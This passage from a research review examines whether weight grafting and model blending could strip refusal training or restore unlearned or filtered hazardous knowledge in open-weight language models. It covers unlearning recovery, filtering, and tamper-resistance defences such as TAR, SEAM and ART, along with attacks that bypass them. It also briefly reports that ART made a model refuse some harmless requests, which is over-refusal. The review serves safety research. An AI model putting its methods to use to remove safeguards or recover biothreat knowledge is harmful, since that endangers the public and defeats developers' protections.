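But the effects of the parts need not add up. Suppose a network has two parts and either one is enough to cause refusal. Installing one part makes an undefended model refuse, but replacing one part in the safeguarded model achieves nothing, because the other still causes refusal. If refusal instead needs both parts, installing only one fails, but replacing either one removes the safeguard. A safeguard that is hard to install piece by piece may therefore be easy to break by replacing a single part.

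The DeepSeek pair looks more like the first case and the Llama pair more like the second. The last step of each search is a rough check, because it compares a hybrid with all the safety-trained MLP blocks to one in which a single block is still undefended. In the Llama pair, the hybrid with one undefended block refused 12 prompts instead of 21 on TwinPrompt and 12 instead of 17 on AdvBench, with no difference on SGXSTest. In the DeepSeek pair, it refused three fewer on AdvBench but one more on SGXSTest and five more on TwinPrompt. These results fit the two patterns, but the hybrids already had undefended attention weights, so they were weaker starting points than a complete safeguarded model.

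The hybrids with safety-trained attention and undefended MLP weights are almost a removal experiment too. Replacing all the MLP weights in the safeguarded model would produce nearly the same model, differing only in the remaining weights, such as those that turn words into numbers at the input. On this reading, replacing the MLP weights reduced refusals from about 30 to between 2 and 10 in the DeepSeek pair, and to between 0 and 5 in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues do not draw this inference.

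Replacing all the MLP weights is also of little use to an attacker, because it replaces most of the network and produces a model close to the undefended relative the attacker already has. The transplant study did not measure the general abilities of its hybrids, so it can't show whether any of them kept a skill that the undefended model lacked. To be worthwhile, a graft would have to remove refusal by changing a much smaller part of the model.

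The multilingual study comes closest to such a test. For the Bengali version of Llama, the researchers varied which layers came from the language specialist and which from the safety specialist. The safety specialist alone gave unsafe answers to 16.6% of requests and the language specialist to 36.9%, as scored by the Qwen judge. A hybrid with a quarter of its layers from the language specialist had a rate of 19.4%, and one with half had a rate of 30.2%. The choice of layers also mattered, as three hybrids that each took 12 of their 32 layers from the language specialist had rates from 20.6% to 28.9%. The rate was highest when the replaced layers extended furthest from the input into the middle of the network. So replacing safety-trained layers can weaken safety gradually, though the language specialist was itself a chat model with some safeguards.

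### Evidence from activations

Researchers have also tested both directions with activation patching. They run two models on the same text and replace one model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, with the other's. This can show where a behaviour can be switched on or off, but it is not a graft because no weights change.

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base and chat versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 80 pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair for being more helpful or less harmful. Moving activations from the chat model into the base model made the preferred answers more likely, with the strongest effect in the middle layers. Moving them the other way changed little. In this test, the behaviour was easier to install than to remove, but the model was small and the test did not count refusals.

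Lee and colleagues suppressed refusal in a Llama chat model by inserting activations into its late layers from a copy that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning. The original's refusal rate fell from at least 93% to zero. Activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned copy left it at 70% to 85%, so most of the effect came from what the donor had learned in harmful fine-tuning. This donor had learned to comply with harmful requests, whereas Chaudhury's base model merely lacked the chat model's training. If that difference also matters when grafting weights, a relative deliberately stripped of safeguards could be a more effective donor than a base model.

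In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took six chat models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning and restored refusal by inserting the original model's activations at a certain depth. They then froze every layer up to about that depth in the original models and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to 4% or less, because training disrupted it through the layers above. The experiment tested fine-tuning rather than grafting, but it suggests that finding where refusal can be restored does not establish where it can be removed or protected.

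### The experiment that is missing

The repair method SafeMERGE also installs safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes doing this by writing a safeguarded model's refusal direction back into the weights of a fine-tuned descendant. The proposal builds on edits that remove such a direction from a model's weights. Unlike grafting, those edits don't require an undefended relative.

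A direct test would take a complete safeguarded model that is clearly more capable than its undefended relative and replace only part of it with the relative's weights. Researchers would need to measure refusal on harmful requests chosen without regard to whether the two models disagreed on them, and check whether the hybrid kept the skills the relative lacked. They could also replace equally large parts elsewhere in the network to see whether location mattered, and use the same parts from a harmlessly fine-tuned relative to see how much of the effect came simply from mixing weights.

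Searches found no published experiment of this kind, although one may exist. Such an experiment would also help test Zong and colleagues' proposal to use training that spreads refusal more redundantly across the network. If that training works, refusal should survive the replacement of any small part of the network.

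## Can a graft bring back knowledge that was unlearned or filtered out?

Unlearning and data filtering target a model's knowledge, so removing refusals is not enough to undo them. Whether a graft can restore that knowledge depends on how much of it remains in the recipient's weights and how much the donor has to supply.

### Refused, suppressed or absent

The Gemma and Qwen scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, suggested that a recipient keeps this knowledge if its only safeguard is refusal training. The donor therefore does not need to have it.

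Unlearning may suppress knowledge without erasing it. The facts remain encoded in the weights, but other changes keep them from affecting the output. Let θ₀ be the model before unlearning, τ_u the weight change that unlearning made, and τ_s the change from later training in useful skills. Blending the finished model with θ₀ gives

λ(θ₀ + τ_u + τ_s) + (1 − λ)θ₀ = θ₀ + λτ_u + λτ_s

Blending shrinks the suppression and the new skills by the same factor, so it helps an attacker only if the knowledge returns while most of the new skills remain. An attacker who knew the unlearning change, τ_u, could subtract it alone and keep all of the new skills, τ_s. This might be possible if the developer had published versions of an older model from before and after similar unlearning, although the older change would have to match the newer one, as with safety vectors.

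Some unlearning methods subtract a task vector from the model's weights. Ilharco and colleagues made CLIP forget image tasks this way, with τ_u = −ατ. Adding ατ back restores the original model exactly, however thorough the forgetting looked in tests.

A model trained on filtered data has no suppressed knowledge to uncover, so the facts must come from the donor.

### Forgotten images that came back

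Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, looked for leftover knowledge in small image classifiers. Researchers can train a second small classifier without the images in question and use it for comparison, whereas they can't easily tell which documents taught a language model a hazardous fact, or how it would answer if it had never seen them.

The team trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose atypical aeroplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A comparison model trained without those 500 photographs recognised slightly fewer than half of them. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on them to about the same level.

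The researchers then trained each model a little longer on only the remaining photographs. For several methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. One of these methods was Circuit Breakers, which was designed for language models and scrambles their internal representation of unwanted material. The comparison model stayed at about 50% after the same extra training, so the unlearned models must have kept the information rather than learned it from the other photographs.

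Recovery varied with the method and the data. One method continued training on the remaining photographs while steadily shrinking the weights, and the graft then raised accuracy on the forgotten images from 41.8% to 66.1%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, a method called SCRUB had removed little, and the graft raised accuracy on the forgotten images only from 85.7% to 93.4%. The comparison model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%.

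These experiments concern individual photographs that a model had memorised. Hazardous knowledge consists of facts that appear in many documents and that a model can partly infer from other facts, so the effect may be larger or smaller in language models.

### Does distance predict recovery?

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that knowledge is easy to recover when unlearning has barely moved the weights. They measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned models and checked for a loss barrier between them. Methods that had moved the weights further were harder to reverse. SCRUB, one of the easiest to reverse, had moved them only a short way and left no barrier. A high barrier separated the comparison model from the original, although both had started from the same random weights.

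How far a method moved the weights predicted resistance to recovery more reliably than a barrier on the line between the two models did. One method deliberately trained in such a barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted recovery less well than methods that moved them far.

The team also designed methods to increase the distance. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the remaining photographs. After one pass through those photographs, the model recognised 43.5% of the forgotten aeroplanes, and further training raised this only to 61.1%. However, its accuracy on new photographs was 84.5% before the further training and 90.1% after it, compared with about 94% for a model that had hardly changed. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly averages a model's weights with random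 ones repeatedly, in effect blending it with an untrained model.

### Distance or placement?

Random noise can also change a model's weights by a large amount without making it forget anything in particular. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that where the weights change matters more than how much. In their view, good unlearning changes weights that matter for the unwanted material and spares those that matter for everything else.

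They measure this with the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). Take a weight W_ij that multiplies input j of a layer. Let f_j be the typical strength of that input when the original model reads the text to be forgotten, and r_j its strength on the text to be retained. The weight's importance for each kind of text is

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If D holds the squares of the changes that unlearning made to the weights, then

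FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input has strength 4 on the unwanted text and 1 on the rest, and these strengths are reversed for the second. This makes F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight by 1 gives D = (1, 0) and a FRAG of about 0.94. Changing both by 1 gives D = (1, 1) and a FRAG of 0, although the weights have moved 1.4 times as far.

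The main experiment used TOFU, a test in which models learn facts about invented people and then must forget some of them. Extraction strength measures how easily a model reproduces the forgotten text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely, from the prompt alone). The table gives averages for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. SP and FRP (Chen and colleagues' own method) delete selected weights, while the other three methods adjust many weights slightly. FRAG values are multiplied by 100.

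| Method | Distance moved | FRAG | Extraction after unlearning | After retraining on retained text | After retraining on both texts | General ability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten text | – | – | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| GradDiff | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
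| SP | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| FRP | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

RMU shows the same pattern as the image experiments. Retraining the RMU model on retained text alone roughly quadrupled its extraction strength, while extraction strength did not change for the model that had never seen the forgotten text. FRP moved the weights less than SP did but allowed slightly less recovery, which is what FRAG predicts but not what the distance the weights moved would predict.

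Across 30 unlearned models of two sizes, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount recovered, compared with −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the models made by FRP, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance, so FRAG's advantage does not depend on FRP, which its inventors designed around it.

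FRAG is much less informative about methods that adjust many weights slightly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Of the three in the table, RMU has the highest FRAG but was the easiest to reverse, while NPO has the lowest but was the hardest. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, SP moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO and had a far higher FRAG. Neither measure predicts that SP would allow more recovery than NPO when retraining used both texts, but it did.

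Chen and colleagues also added plain noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving the weights about as far as FRP had. The model's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so retraining had little to restore, and FRAG correctly gave it a low score. This control doesn't show that the noise method of Siddiqui and colleagues fails, because it left out the repair training that their method applies after the noise. Placement seems to add information that distance lacks, but distance still seems relevant.

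Selective deletion can also reduce general knowledge. On the same Qwen model, FRP reduced cybersecurity accuracy to 42.9%, and retraining on other text did not bring it back, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU kept MMLU at 78.2% and reduced cybersecurity accuracy to 47.9%, but retraining restored it to 55.2%.

### How reversible is unlearning in language models?

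Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it damages the model's other abilities. The goal of unlearning is irreversible forgetting that leaves those other abilities intact. They describe this goal as exceptionally hard to achieve and report one case that appears to meet it.

In one test, researchers made Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, forget scientific abstracts and computer code. One method lowered its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on how strongly they applied it. One round of retraining on the forgotten material returned accuracy to about 77%, though the recovery could partly reflect new learning. The model's internal representations had remained largely intact, which is better evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed. Retraining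 on other text also brought knowledge back, but more slowly.

After many successive unlearning requests, some models lost their other abilities too. Retraining repaired some of these models almost completely, but others never recovered. So a model that performs badly on everything may still contain most of its knowledge or may have lost it for good, and its test scores alone do not show which.

Knowledge can sometimes return without any training. Xu and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues cite work in which quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, restored unlearned knowledge in language models. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to one decimal place makes both values 0.3 and erases the change. The distances in the table imply changes of only roughly 0.00002 per weight for the three methods that adjust many weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that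 quantization did not restore the forgotten photographs in their classifiers. They suggest that unlearning changes each weight less in a large language model than in a small classifier.

Xu and colleagues found that quantization, jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt all failed once unlearning had badly damaged a model. They attribute these failures to the techniques changing the parameters little or not at all. A graft could still work on such a model, because it can change the parameters a lot and the donor's representations may be intact.

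### From retraining to grafting

When retraining recovers unlearned knowledge, it shows that an unlearned model can still contain that knowledge, but this is only indirect evidence about whether a graft could recover it. Retraining adjusts the weights step by step in whatever direction reduces the error, while a blend moves them straight towards the donor's weights. Retraining might therefore recover knowledge that blending does not.

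The barrier tests of Siddiqui and colleagues come closer, because they blended the original classifier with each unlearned one. For SCRUB, the blends kept working along the whole line between the two models. The original had memorised the aeroplane images to be forgotten, and the unlearned model recognised about half of them, so accuracy on those images must rise somewhere on the way from the unlearned model to the original. The paper plots that curve but does not discuss where the rise occurs. In addition, the donor was the original model itself, and none of the unlearned classifiers had gained new skills that would make a graft worthwhile.

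Unlearned models usually remain close enough to their originals for blending to be plausible, and developers have a reason to keep them close. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed twelve artistic styles or objects from an image generator. When they removed them one after another, the weights drifted steadily further from the original, and the model lost the ability to draw other things. When they removed all of them at once, the weights drifted about as far as for a single removal, and the model kept more of its abilities. If L is the error on everything the model should retain, θ* the unlearned weights and H the curvature of L at the original weights θ₀, then to a second-order approximation

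|L(θ*) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ‖∇L(θ₀)‖ · ‖θ* − θ₀‖ + ½‖H‖ · ‖θ* − θ₀‖²

Keeping an unlearned model close to the original limits the possible damage to its other abilities. Lee, Mai and colleagues also found that merging separately unlearned copies reduced drift and preserved more abilities, so the copies were similar enough to combine. An unlearning method that preserves other abilities well may therefore also leave a model that is easy to merge with its relatives.

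A model that resists retraining may not resist grafting. Chen and colleagues explain FRP's success by noting that training updates each weight in proportion to the strength of its input. Training on ordinary text therefore barely changes a weight whose input is inactive on that text, so an edit to that weight survives. A graft applies the same arithmetic to every weight, whether its input is active or not, and a relative from before the deletion still has the deleted values. The protection that FRAG measures therefore has no obvious bearing on grafts.

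### Knowledge that the model never learned

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of suppressed knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed from the final stage of training.

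O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice questions, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored near chance, while their general abilities matched the unfiltered model's.

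They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one, and resisted this attack more than ten times as well as earlier defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast between unlearned classifiers and one that had never seen the images.

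According to the critique of this result mentioned in the first section, missing knowledge does not guarantee resistance, because two models that know equally little can learn at different speeds. A graft's success depends on whether the recipient's weights can use knowledge stored in the donor's, not directly on how quickly the recipient learns.

In one experiment, the filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when the prompt included its abstract, which shows that they can use the knowledge when they receive it as text. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood the attack when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. An attacker who already has the right documents may therefore not need a graft. The experiment doesn't show that a graft would work, because grafted weights must match the model's internal representations, whereas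 the model has already learned to read text.

Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models trained without toxic or generally harmful text, which were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that a tendency to comply with harmful requests, unlike specialised knowledge, does not depend on a small set of documents. Filtering therefore cannot replace a refusal safeguard, and a graft could remove refusal without restoring any filtered text.

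### When an unfiltered twin is also public

O'Brien and colleagues released both the filtered and unfiltered models so that other researchers could compare them. The unfiltered model has the same architecture, similar general abilities and the knowledge the filtered one lacks, so a graft would be useful only if the filtered model later received training that the unfiltered one did not.

An unfiltered twin is a less suitable donor than it appears. If developers train both models from scratch, the twins do not share a pretrained base, and a shared random start did not prevent barriers between most of Frankle and colleagues' classifiers. The comparison model in *From Dormant to Deleted* is an even closer parallel. It was trained without 1% of the original model's images, and a high barrier still separated the two. Filtering changes far more of the data. Realigning the units, as described in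 the second section, would probably help only a little.

All of that evidence comes from image classifiers, most of them small, and large language models may behave differently. The twins may also share much more of their training, and a fairly short shared period was enough to make Frankle and colleagues' classifiers easy to blend. A developer could save money by training one model most of the way and then splitting it into a filtered and an unfiltered version for the last stage. Blending those two would probably leave a working model. If the hazardous knowledge came mostly from that last stage, blending might also transfer it to the filtered version.

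Another possible donor is a descendant of the filtered model that somebody has since taught the missing knowledge. It has exactly the same base model as the recipient, so the two should combine more easily. Lin and colleagues' language transfers show that this can work for harmless abilities. But somebody would first have to train the donor, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resist this training. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Grafting would let other people reuse the donor's knowledge without having the data.

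O'Brien and colleagues tested three kinds of tampering: fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, fine-tuning on harmless text, and perturbing the model's internal activations. They did not test combining the weights of a filtered and an unfiltered model, though their public models would allow it. Such a test would need the version of WMDP that prevents a model from comparing answers, because a blended model could otherwise score higher by getting better at guessing.

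## Do defences built against fine-tuning also hold against grafts?

Grafts would matter most against a released model that resisted fine-tuning, and several research teams are trying to build such models. Two of the best-known methods are TAR, which trains a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning, and SEAM, which trains it to break down when fine-tuned this way. Neither training objective would obviously stop a graft. However, none of the evaluations described below included a graft on a protected model, so the claim that these defences fail against grafts is an inference.

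### TAR rehearses the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. In each round of further training, TAR copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would for up to 64 steps, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The aim is to minimise

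a · E[H(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, H for the harm that the attacked model can do, and E for the average over a set of such attacks. R penalises damage to ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance. R combines the model's error in predicting harmless text with how far its internal representations of that text have moved from those of the initial safeguarded model.

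The choice of H matters a great deal. The team first tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the error stayed low at later steps. For hazardous knowledge, the team therefore rewarded the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word of hazardous text. This eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

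In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the undefended model answered 70.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The TAR model scored 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. A model given ordinary unlearning with RMU rose from 31.2% to 64.9% after fine-tuning attacks. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary chat model.

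### SEAM makes harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces a defence called SEAM. A SEAM model should work normally until someone trains it on harmful data, and then lose its general abilities.

The method relies on gradients. A gradient lists how quickly the error on some set of examples changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. A harmful training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the error on harmless tasks by about

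−η g_h · g_b = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_h, g_b)

If the two gradients point the same way, their cosine is positive and harmful training also reduces the error on harmless tasks. SEAM adds the cosine to its training objective and pushes it towards −1, so each step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its other answers worse. A second term raises the error on harmful answers in advance, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. A third term trains the model to refuse.

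Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model and a SEAM version on 1,000 harmful examples. The table shows the results, averaged over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 100. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, and it was about 51 for both models before the attack.

| Learning rate of the attack | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
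|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Middle | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the SEAM model close to guessing on some tests. When the team trained a version without the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged its general abilities, so that term causes the collapse. The team also tried to get around the defence by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones. With one harmful example in five, the ordinary model's harmfulness rose to 76.6, but the SEAM model's rose only to 9.5. Wang and colleagues left to future work attacks designed to achieve a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

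### Paths and end points

Both defences control what happens when someone trains the released weights by gradient descent. Grafting involves no training, because the attacker computes the final weights directly from two existing models.

Suppose a model had a single weight, which is 0 in the safeguarded version and 10 in the undefended relative. A defence has flattened the harmful error around 0 to a slope of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, each training step moves the weight by 0.001, so reaching 5 would take 5,000 steps if the slope stayed the same. An equal blend of the two versions sets the weight to 5 at once, whatever the slope.

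TAR measures harm only at the points its simulated attacks reach, and SEAM controls only how two gradients relate. Neither objective includes the undefended relative. At λ = 0 the blend is that relative, so no change to the safeguarded model can alter it. A defence might still force the attacker to move the blend so close to the relative that it loses the safeguarded model's extra skill.

SEAM could have some effect when the blend is close to the safeguarded model. Let d be the undefended relative's weights minus the safeguarded model's. A small move towards the relative changes the error on harmless tasks by about (1 − λ) g_b · d. If d pointed in the direction of harmful training, blending in a little of the relative would damage the model. But SEAM sets the angle between g_b and g_h, not between g_b and d. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and a useful graft may be large.

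Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering attacks as attacks that directly modify a model's weights, which would include grafts, but say they consider only fine-tuning. They also assume that an attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computing power used for pretraining, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards instead. This assumption is less reassuring for grafts, because the attacker needs very little computing power, but the donor may contain the results of extensive training that somebody else did.

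How well a defence resists fine-tuning can depend on the attacker's learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to restore hazardous biological knowledge to a TAR-protected version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the lowest learning rate, the model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it reached 63.8% in about 66 steps. Because the defence depends so much on the learning rate, there is little reason for confidence that it would hold against grafting, which involves no training steps.

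### Could the extra training spoil a blend anyway?

A defence can hinder grafts without being designed to. TAR and SEAM both change the weights, perhaps enough that the protected model no longer combines well with its relatives.

Rosati and colleagues offer a theory that makes this possibility more precise, although they apply it only to fine-tuning. They treat resistance to training as a matter of slowing it down. In one result that they use, the number of steps k that ordinary gradient descent needs is

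k ≥ (K‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve, θ₀ is the released model, θ* is the set of weights that the attacker's training is heading for, and ε is how flat the loss must become before training counts as finished. Sharper curvature and greater distance both mean more steps.

The bound on blending from the second section also depends on curvature and distance, so a defence that increases either one weakens the guarantee that a blend will work. This supports the counter-argument, but a weaker guarantee does not mean that the blend will fail.

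The evidence on distance is mixed. Rosati and colleagues write that methods designed to maximise it have proved ineffective, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for new tasks. But in the image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues, unlearning was harder to reverse when it had moved the weights further. The training procedures suggest that TAR and SEAM models stay fairly close to their relatives. TAR penalises changes in how the model represents ordinary text, which should help keep each unit in its original role, and SEAM trains for only 500 steps. However, TAR's model lost more than 12 points of general knowledge, so it changed in ways that matter for ordinary tasks. The BERT experiments also showed that models fine-tuned from the same base can end up on opposite sides of a barrier.

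Another defence, Rosati and colleagues' own SpecDef, shows how increased curvature could ruin a blend. It greatly enlarges selected parts of a weight matrix and inserts an extra layer that cancels the enlargement. The model's output stays the same, but training has to take tiny steps. In a one-weight version, SpecDef might turn a weight of 2 into 2,000 and add a layer after it that multiplies by 0.001. The undefended relative still has a weight of 2 and no extra layer, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1. An equal blend would have weights of 1,001 and 0.5005, whose product is about 501 instead of 2.

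This protection may be shallow. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can undo a broad class of such methods, including SpecDef, by modestly increasing the model's size. Their proof concerns fast fine-tuning, not merging, but it gives reason not to rely on changes that leave the model's function intact. Some researchers have designed such changes specifically to prevent merging.

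Researchers could settle much of this for TAR and SEAM by blending a protected model with the chat model it came from at a series of interpolation weights. For each blend, they would measure refusals or hazardous knowledge, along with general ability. The defence would offer little protection if the safeguard weakened while general ability survived, but it would be a useful barrier if general ability collapsed first. Repeating the blends with the model as it was before TAR or SEAM training would show how much the defence had added. Repeating them with a copy whose weights had been moved equally far by harmless training would show whether distance alone explained the result.

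A complete test of a graft would also need a protected model with a skill that the undefended relative lacked.

### What tests of tamper resistance cover

Research teams have usually tested their defences with their own attacks and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common set of attacks, defences and tests. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

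Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two of these use harmless data, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident, and the other six use harmful data in various forms and languages. The ninth attack alters internal representations while the model runs. None merges models or transplants layers.

For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. The team kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers among those that lowered the model's score by no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

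TAR did slightly better than the other defences, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. But it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 45% to about 18%. Some of this drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but more flexible marking raised the score to only 24%.

TAR's apparent strength also depended on the judge. With a second automatic judge, its average harmfulness across the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from resistance to the attacks and how much from the damage TAR does to the model, because a model that answers most questions badly will also give less specific and convincing harmful answers.

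Hossain and colleagues tested SDD, a defence that, like SEAM, is intended to make a model's answers worse after malicious fine-tuning. They did not test SEAM itself. With SDD, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's score.

Another of their experiments shows how closely a defence can depend on the attack used to develop it. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak fine-tuning attack, which used few steps and little harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned defence cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences tested. Since protection against weak fine-tuning didn't carry over to strong fine-tuning, it would be optimistic to assume that it carries over to grafts.

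TamperBench limits how much ability a model can lose in an attack. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. The same limit would be useful in a test of grafts, because a graft could also leave a model harmful but much less capable.

The 26 attacks on TAR and all the attacks in the main experiments on SEAM were fine-tuning, so these tests, like TamperBench, included no grafts.

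### Tampering that needs no training

Researchers have begun to test other ways around these defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance. People who run a model on their own machines can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which costs much less than training it.

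The study tested three models: a small model that had received safety training during pretraining, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. Both kinds of manipulation substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test models at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release. It didn't test grafts, though weight-level tests could include them.

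Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that edits requiring no fine-tuning raised harmful compliance in models protected by SEAM and, to a lesser extent, TAR.

This is the closest evidence on grafts because it shows that someone can bypass a defence against fine-tuning by changing the model in another way, which supports the argument about paths and end points. But those edits target refusal directly, whereas a graft depends on another model's weights fitting into the recipient, so their success doesn't guarantee that a graft would work.

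The better result for TAR suggests that some resistance may carry over to attacks that the developers never simulated. But the TAR model in this study may also have done better because it was less capable, and therefore worse at producing answers that a judge considers harmful. Before any edit, it scored 47.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary chat model and 63.0% for SEAM.

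Kuo and colleagues conclude from their results that robust protection will require removing harmful knowledge from the model itself, because pretrained models already contain a good deal of it and an attacker often needs only to remove the refusals that hide it. If that knowledge were gone, a donor would have to supply it as well as remove the refusals.

### ART and INSEP

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a defence against edits that remove an internal direction associated with refusal, commonly called abliteration. ART works like TAR but simulates these edits instead of fine-tuning. Each training step measures how readily the edited model produces harmful text, then adjusts the original weights so that it does so less readily. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's desired answers.

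ART alone lowered the success rate of the edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 34 percentage points, to 65%. It did not protect against fine-tuning, which succeeded on 76.8% of harmful prompts with ART and 76.6% without it. TAR and SEAM have the opposite problem. Training against one kind of weight change does not necessarily protect against another, even when both aim to remove the same refusals.

Combining defences helped somewhat. TAR alone reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 50.4%, and adding ART reduced it to 43.0%, but the edits still succeeded 67.0% of the time against the combination. No defence brought harmful compliance back to the level of an unattacked model. ART can also make a model too cautious. In a small Gemma model, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from zero to 11%, although adding it to TAR lowered that rate.

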